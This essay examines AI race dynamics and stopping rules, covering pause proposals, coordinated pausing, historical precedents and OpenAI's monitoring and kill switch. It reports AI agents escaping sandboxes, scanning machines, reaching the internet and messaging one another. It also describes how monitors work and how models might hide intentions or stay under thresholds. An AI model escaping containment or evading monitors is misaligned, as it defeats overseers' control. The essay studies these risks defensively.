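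Other critics think Anthropic would gain from the laws it wants. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that rules suited to companies with many lawyers would let leading companies keep newcomers out. Amodei's proposals apply only to frontier developers, so small companies are protected only until they try to become large ones. Tech Trenches adds that a draft bill Anthropic promoted in October was much weaker. Under that bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

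Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the measures sincere enough but far too small. If AI systems need six more generations to escape human control, a 14-day wait for each postpones the disaster by 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days. The tester who found dangers in GPT-4 after two months would have missed them in a 14-day wait but found them just in time in a 60-day one.

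Häggström wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its rivals do. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives the opposing argument in numbers. Suppose things go well 80% of the time if Anthropic stays in the race, 60% if it leaves the race to others, and 95% if everyone stops. Anthropic should then stop only if it has at least a 57% chance of persuading the others to stop too. The two sides disagree mostly about that chance, and nobody has good evidence of what it is.

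Amodei's theory, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is that rivals copy good practices. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. The theory has some support, since OpenAI matched his September promise to admit embedded evaluators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz answers that a company at the front also draws others into racing faster, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators quite the access it promised. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. These releases began before Amodei's essay, so they don't show that Google ignored it, but there is no sign yet that any rival has copied the delay.

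### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI, which had paused its training in September, made two proposals for common limits in November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the first on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. OpenAI reports its logarithm, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the newest models' predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 2.2 or fewer.

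Pachocki thinks major new abilities appear as this figure falls, and that no one knows beforehand which ones they will be. He expects more of them between 0.70 and 0.68, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He wants developers to agree on a limit they won't cross until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He didn't propose a first limit or a date (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*).

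Mint's *Explained* lists weaknesses that Pachocki admits in a limit based on perplexity. Companies test on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Perplexity also doesn't capture chain-of-thought reasoning, which makes models far more capable without lowering their scores. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still pull ahead of competitors through other kinds of training, so Pachocki would combine perplexity with other measurements.

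Publishing the figures also shows competitors where OpenAI stands, but Pachocki considers publication worthwhile. In the race model, this kind of knowledge can increase the danger, because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. But companies need a shared measure to keep to a common limit. The danger is greatest if they publish their positions and then fail to agree on a limit.

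Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, followed on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and proof of adequate safeguards before a developer passes each threshold. They want competition to continue because they say it gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports their complaint that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. They said OpenAI's September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". Like Pachocki, they gave no numerical threshold at which anyone would have to stop.

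### What an agreement could change

The race model shows why companies might want a safety agreement and why they might break it. When μ and e are both 1 and two teams know nothing about each other's skill, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. Each wins half the time, which gives it a 25% chance of a safe win. If both keep a promise of full safety, each still wins half the time, but its chance of a safe win rises to 50%. A team that secretly cuts its safety to about 0.82 raises its own chance to 54% and lowers its rival's to 33%. Each team gains far more from the agreement than from cheating on it, but the agreement still needs some way to detect cheating.

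Biologists managed to postpone some experiments in the 1970s, when they had just learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert genes from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. Nobody had been hurt, and the group acknowledged that the risks were potential rather than demonstrated.

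As far as anyone knows, biologists kept to the moratorium. It lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter precautions for experiments of greater estimated danger, but kept a few experiments off limits. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned the recommendations into rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared dangers did not appear. By the definition used here, the moratorium was probably a false halt, though it did little harm and ended on schedule.

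The halt covered particular experiments and lasted seven months. Scientists who ignored it would have had trouble publishing their results or getting another grant. The scientists competed mainly for credit. Berg (2008) pointed out in *Nature* that most of them had worked for public institutions and could speak freely, and that this had changed as biologists joined private companies.

The NIH's safety rules for recombinant DNA research came under strain once money was involved. In *Invisible Frontiers* (1987), Hall describes the race to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it. Harvard's team had to take its work to a high-security laboratory in England. The company Genentech won the race in 1978 with a gene built from chemicals, so the rules for natural human DNA did not apply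 to its work.

AI companies have far more at stake than those biologists did, and they can't easily see one another's work. The biologists gained little from a forbidden experiment unless they could publish it in a journal, but a company can profit from a training run that nobody else knows about. The agreement would also have to include companies in China, where American funders and journals have little influence.

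### Coordinated pausing and competition law

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in which AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work, and the other developers are told and pause similar work too. They study the danger, add safeguards and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

A scheme in which all developers pause when one reports a bad result removes much of the penalty for reporting it, because rivals can't use the pause to get ahead. It also makes false halts more common, and a company that is behind might welcome one. If each of five developers has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, and any alarm stops all five, the chance of a needless general pause is about 23%.

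Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, hire a common auditor whose findings bind them all, or be required to pause by law. Part of the third version already exists, since METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company has to stop if METR finds a problem at the other.

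Competition law is a serious obstacle to the second and third versions. An agreement among competitors to hold back products looks like a cartel, and good intentions may not excuse it. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court answered that competitors can't legally justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous.

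An agreement on how to test models or to share warnings about a specific flaw would be easier to defend than an agreement on when to release models. Courts often allow common standards when these help customers more than they hurt competition. Legal uncertainty alone might still keep company lawyers from approving a call to a rival during an emergency. Amodei has suggested that governments might have to arrange the discussions and grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

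The fourth version largely avoids the problem, because companies that obey a law aren't forming a cartel. It would also relieve the pressure from any rival the law covers. But an American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. If Häggström's six generations each began with the 60-day wait that Amodei proposes, the waits would total almost a year, which is about the longest lead that Amodei says American companies usually have. The real delay would be shorter, since people could keep working on the next model without the newest one's help. Even so, a much longer wait would probably require China's agreement or some other way to keep its developers from catching up.

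## Stopping rules set in advance

The pharmacy company can decide in advance what would make it halt its own product, even though it can't stop its rival from launching. Suppose it agreed months ago to roll back any update that gives three dangerous answers in the first 175 sessions that pharmacists grade. The people at Wednesday's meeting then only have to count the dangerous answers. The company already weighed injured patients against the contract with the pharmacy chain, when no launch was at stake and nobody knew which manager a halt would embarrass.

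A rule can also change the default, so that people in a hurry are no longer more likely to leave the update running. Statisticians have worked out the error rates of some stopping rules, such as sequential tests and the boundaries used in clinical trials. Most others are rougher, and the people who write them often leave parts out.

### The parts of a rule

The table sets a possible rule for the pharmacy company beside the one that OpenAI announced in August 2026.

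| Part | Pharmacy company | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Dangerous answers in graded sessions | Signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to get around safeguards |
| Threshold | Three in the first 175 sessions | A likely violation of a critical security boundary |
| Who may stop | The engineer or pharmacist on call | The safety, security and research teams |
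| If nobody can tell | Roll back after six hours | Pause after 30 minutes |
| What permits a restart | A full comparison finds the update no worse than the old version | No condition announced |

The last two parts are easy to forget because they seem unnecessary until someone needs them. NASA's launch constraint for the eroded O-rings had little effect because the manager who imposed it could also waive it. At OpenAI in July 2026, the evaluations restarted when the server worked again, because nobody had set any other condition for restarting them.

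Who should stop a deployment depends on how much time there is. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, profiles Zico Kolter, a computer scientist whose four-member panel can hold back a release it finds unsafe. A panel like that can study a new model for weeks, but it would be too slow if an agent escaped its sandbox at three in the morning, so OpenAI needs a separate rule for the staff on call.

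### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI's August rule relies on a monitoring system in which small classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's tool use, any reasoning it wrote down and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If a violation of a critical security boundary seems likely, the alert gets the highest priority and goes to the teams in the table, who then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

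The rule covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August it has also covered any other use of Astra with tools.

On 27 June, before the August rule existed, the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the evaluation. If the rule had been in force and the system had given the alert the highest priority, they would have had to pause the evaluation unless they could clear the alert. Explaining the alert wouldn't have been enough, and they couldn't have cleared it because the agents really were scanning other machines.

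The rule also makes a halt easier to order. The people ordering it don't have to convince anyone that the danger is real, as Thiokol's engineers had to, and they can't be accused of panicking if they halted only because time ran out.

Halting whenever staff can't settle an alert within 30 minutes will cause more false halts than halting only for confirmed dangers. Suppose the system raises 100 highest-priority alerts in a year, and five are real. Within 30 minutes, the staff clear 80 of the false alerts and confirm one of the real ones, which leaves 19 unsettled, four of them real. If they halted only for confirmed dangers, they would halt once and miss four breaches. Under the 30-minute rule, they would halt 20 times and miss none, but 15 of the halts would be false.

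Whether that is too many depends on what a pause costs. An unsettled alert in this example has a 21% chance of being real, so a pause is worthwhile if it costs less than 21% of the harm it would prevent in a real breach. If each pause wastes $100,000 of computing and staff time, it is worthwhile only if stopping a real breach would prevent more than about $475,000 of harm. A developer can usually restart a training run from a saved copy, so a short false halt wastes hours rather than the whole run.

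The time limit is a compromise too. A two-hour limit might let the staff clear ten more false alerts, but each real breach they couldn't confirm would continue for another 90 minutes.

These numbers are invented, and nobody outside OpenAI can replace them with real ones. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company hasn't published how often it stops jobs or how many stops were for false alerts. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether staff follow the rule carefully or just satisfy it by clearing every alert in the 29th minute.

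Monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing for each monitored task, even when nothing goes wrong. OpenAI told a reporter that it won't pass the cost on to customers, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, it didn't say what share of its computing it monitors. If it monitored half, the total would rise by about 10%.

### The rule's first public test

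The first publicly known test of the rule came on 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In July, eleven days passed between the agents' second escape and the alert that exposed them.

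Under the rule, the run should have stopped within about 45 minutes of the breach unless someone had shown the alert to be false. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and that the model kept running for two and a half hours after the alert, about two hours past the limit. Setting a deadline for the decision does little good if the shutdown doesn't work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, judged the security upgrades made after July insufficient, which is fair for the network restrictions and the shutdown but less so for the monitoring.

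OpenAI's *Control Room* describes an off switch that the company introduced in November. Each research job has an identification number, and whenever a job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model first checks whether the job still has permission. If someone withdraws that permission, the model stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the system briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking each one again. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI put the switch in the software that runs the models because all jobs must get their output from a small number of common systems. The code for individual jobs is a poor place for a safety device because researchers write it themselves and change it often.

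If Control Room itself fails, models stop producing output. This works like a 30-minute rule with no waiting period, so a job stops as soon as the system can't verify that it has permission. Every Control Room failure therefore causes a false halt across much of OpenAI's research, which the company evidently prefers to a switch that fails unnoticed.

The switch takes 35 seconds, about 1% of the hour that an alert and its review can take, so a faster switch would save little time. Letting the monitor stop a job without waiting for staff would save far more. The monitor can already do this, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, but staff then have no chance to clear a false alert before the job stops.

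Even an instant stop can come too late. OpenAI warns developers who use its models that its monitoring runs while an agent works, so the agent may finish an action before the monitor flags it, and stopping the agent doesn't undo that action.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The American share-trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, while its staff tried to work out what was wrong. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, reconstructed the morning's events in an October 2013 order.

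Knight had written new code for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was opening that day. The code was meant to go onto eight servers, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked his work. The new code reused a marker that had once switched on a trading function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When trading opened at 9:30, orders carrying the marker reached the missed server and activated the old function, which kept buying and selling without recording that it had already filled the orders. It produced over four million trades from 212 customer orders.

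Starting an hour and a half earlier, at about 8:01, one of Knight's systems had sent 97 emails to a group of employees, each containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them as they arrived.

Knight also had no written procedure for such an incident, so its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. To try to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This rollback restored the dangerous old version, so orders carrying the marker activated Power Peg on those servers too.

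Halting the system would have been simpler than repairing it. The technicians had to know what was wrong to repair it, and they guessed wrongly under pressure, but they could have halted it knowing only that it was sending unwanted orders. A good rule therefore requires people to stop first and diagnose afterwards, at least when stopping is safe. Stopping isn't perfectly safe for a trading firm, which may be left holding shares it has to sell at a loss, but Knight was acquiring more such shares every second.

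A 30-minute rule wouldn't have saved Knight. If the losses built up evenly, the firm would have lost about $300 million before the time ran out. It needed an automatic limit. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. By the end the firm held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold without owning, so at an even pace it would have passed the $2 million limit in roughly a second.

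### A halt that people can see coming

Automatic limits can also make trouble worse. In early January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading when prices move too far. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies rose or fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if the move reached 7%.

On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5%. When trading resumed after the pause, the index took only about seven minutes to extend its loss to 7%. On 7 January it hit both limits again, and the whole trading day, including the pause, lasted around half an hour. That evening the regulator suspended the rule, which had been in force for four trading days.

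*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) models how the prospect of a trading halt can make the halt more likely. In the model, optimistic investors borrow money to buy extra shares. They need to be able to sell if bad news comes, and can't do so while the market is closed, so they have to sell as a halt approaches. The buyers are pessimistic investors who will pay only a low price, so the index swings more and more violently near the limit that triggers the halt and becomes more likely to hit it. Economists call this the magnet effect. Circuit breakers can still leave investors in the model better off overall if much of the trading is misguided speculation.

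The Chinese episode fits the theory but doesn't prove it. Investors were already worried about a weakening currency, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Prices fell much further that month without the circuit breaker. American exchanges had a similar rule in March 2020, with a first limit at 7% and a second at 13%. They halted trading on four days that month, and the market didn't reach the second limit on any of them. China's limits were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry. The evidence counts more against setting the limits so close together than against automatic halts in general.

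People who would lose from halting an AI system can act before the halt comes, as traders can in a market. If the pharmacies know that a tenth complaint will switch off their assistant, some may not report it. Holden Karnofsky said Anthropic's old commitments had created a similar pressure to understate what models could do. The pharmacy company can reduce the problem by basing its rule on answers that it picks at random and grades itself, since the pharmacies can't influence the result.

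The monitored model might also learn to stay below the threshold. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes down, but researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real aims (Fortune, 2026). Jakub Pachocki told Fortune that OpenAI had designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in this reasoning. The classifiers that inspect internal activity are a partial safeguard, because a model probably has less control over its internal activity than over what it writes.

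### What companies have promised in writing

Many AI companies publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that explains how they will handle the most serious risks. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, graded twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

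The SaferAI researchers think a framework should work as a set of if-then rules, each pairing a measure of danger with a measure of protection. If the danger passes a certain level, the protection has to reach a specified level too. If the company can't manage that, it pauses until it can.

Few companies have written anything so definite. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, since their thresholds tend to depend on words like "severe" that nobody can measure. A company that hasn't defined unacceptable risk also can't show that the risk has become acceptable again, so a restart is as hard to judge as a halt. Seven of the companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, who might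 have checked these judgments.

The graders took their standard from an earlier SaferAI proposal, which some of them helped write, so a low score partly reflects that a company organises its policy differently. They also accept that scoring involves judgement and that a company may do more or less than it writes in its policy. The finding that the policies are vaguely worded is more solid than the percentages, since anyone can check it by reading the policies. Some companies have since revised their policies, not always to make them stricter.

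Restart conditions are still the weakest part of stopping rules, even those that companies have used. After the September breach, OpenAI said that its pause would last until it had confirmed the repair and done more red-teaming, which means having people or AI systems attack the safeguards to find weaknesses (*OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*). An outsider could in principle verify the repair. But the red-teaming condition didn't require any particular result, so OpenAI could technically have met it even if every attack had succeeded. In practice, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that the red-teaming found. It was more definite about the model involved in the breach, which it said it would not train any further.

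In July, OpenAI described a lighter arrangement for long sessions in which a model works on its own. A monitor pauses the session, and the user can let the model continue if the alarm is false. This keeps mistaken pauses short, but the user who judges the alarm also wants the work finished.

Plans for handling incidents seem to be no further along than the frameworks. For *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders and experts ranked the work AI security most needs. They ranked incident-response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, but not among the ten most important areas. They apparently saw playbooks as a cost-effective improvement that nobody has made yet. They wanted plans that account for how AI products often reach users through several companies, because a plan for ordinary software may not specify which company has to switch the model off. Several of the people behind the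 paper work for firms that sell security services and could gain from its advice.

### Giving the decision to an AI model

If people are too slow and fixed limits too crude, a company could let an AI model decide whether to halt or continue. OpenAI partly does this when a monitor stops a job. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) tested whether models given such a decision look for evidence of danger before they launch a product, and what they do when they find some.

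Tafveez wrote 900 scenarios set in fields such as healthcare, banking fraud and computer security. In each one, a model has to decide whether to launch a system at once or look at safety evidence first. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150 and a halt earns nothing. The scenarios vary the chance of a problem (10%, 40% or 70%), its severity and the number of points deducted for looking (0, 10, 30 or 60). In some scenarios, looking loses no points but triggers a review that may cancel the project. A model that looks learns what the problem is, and can then halt, proceed or take partial measures. Four models each went through every scenario five times.

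When directly offered a safety report, Claude Opus 4.8 looked at it 96% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72%, GPT-5.5 68% and o3 48%. The older model, o3, looked at 15% of the reports when the possible harm was negligible and 89% when it was high. In a separate experiment with 50 scenarios, all four models looked every time when they could do so without giving up points. When looking meant giving up 60 points, Opus looked 72% of the time, GPT-5.5 33%, Sonnet 32% and o3 18%.

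The probability of a problem hardly affected how often the models looked, although it should have. If every problem leads to a failure after launch, looking saves 150 points when there is a problem. By the C/L rule, a model should therefore look whenever the probability exceeds the point deduction for looking divided by 150. At a probability of 10%, it should look only if the deduction is 0 or 10 points. At 70%, it should look at any of the four deductions. Raising the probability from 10% to 70% made the models look at most 21 percentage points more often, even though nearly all of them explained their choices in terms of expected value.

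The models did better once they had seen the evidence. When the finding called for a halt, both Claude models halted every time, while GPT-5.5 did so in 94% of cases and o3 in 88%. Their main weakness was therefore in deciding whether to look at the evidence, as it was for Knight's staff with the 97 emails.

The scenarios are short written exercises with points at stake, and the models may have recognised them as tests, so these percentages could be quite different in a real company. The four models are also no longer the most capable. But the results suggest an easy precaution, which is to make the model look every time instead of letting it decide whether looking is worthwhile. Some evidence supports this. When looking meant giving up 60 points, GPT-5.5 and Opus looked more often if Tafveez added that they would have a duty to act on what they found, perhaps because this made the check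 seem like part of the procedure. The addition made little difference to o3 and Sonnet.

### Dangers that nobody listed

Stopping rules cover only the situations that the people who wrote them thought of. OpenAI, for example, probably had no rule in May 2026 about agents leaving one another messages on a software server. Most of the twelve companies SaferAI graded scored close to zero on plans for finding unknown risks, and Ziosi and colleagues observe that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

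A company can partly get around this by writing rules about its own assumptions instead of particular dangers. OpenAI now requires a safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough, for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. For the run that went wrong in September, the safety case depended on the assumptions that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitors would notice if it did. The first assumption proved false, which was reason enough to stop, whatever the model did online. A rule requiring a halt whenever an assumption in the safety case turns out to be false would also have applied on 27 June, since OpenAI had relied on its agents working alone in their sandboxes.

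People still need the power to halt when no rule applies, as O'Brien and colleagues recommended in *Deployment corrections*. Staff may come to treat a rule that hasn't been triggered as permission to continue, much as NASA's managers relied on the booster's official temperature range the evening before the Challenger launch.

### Rules that change when they bind

Critics of voluntary rules also object that companies rewrite them as soon as they become burdensome, and a good deal of evidence supports this. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and OpenAI was revising its framework while applying it to Astra. SaferAI's researchers found that several commitments had weakened between versions. Because companies often kept no record of their reasons, readers couldn't tell whether a change improved the rules or weakened them.

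But some rules should be dropped. China's regulator abandoned its circuit breaker after it was triggered on two days, and was probably right to, because it was badly designed. If rules could never be changed, any mistakes in them would be permanent, and companies would probably write very weak rules.

A company can instead restrict when a change takes effect. The pharmacy company could make any change to its rule take effect after 30 days and never apply to a halt already under way. It could still correct a bad rule, but it couldn't relax it on Wednesday to save Thursday's launch. If it published each change with the reason, customers could judge whether the company had learned something or merely found the rule inconvenient.

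A law can make stopping rules even harder to change. California requires the largest developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of those frameworks. Lawyers don't yet agree on what counts as a violation, and a fine of that size may be smaller than the cost of stopping a large training run. The law could also encourage vague promises, because a company that has written only that it "may consider" a pause can hardly violate its framework by continuing.
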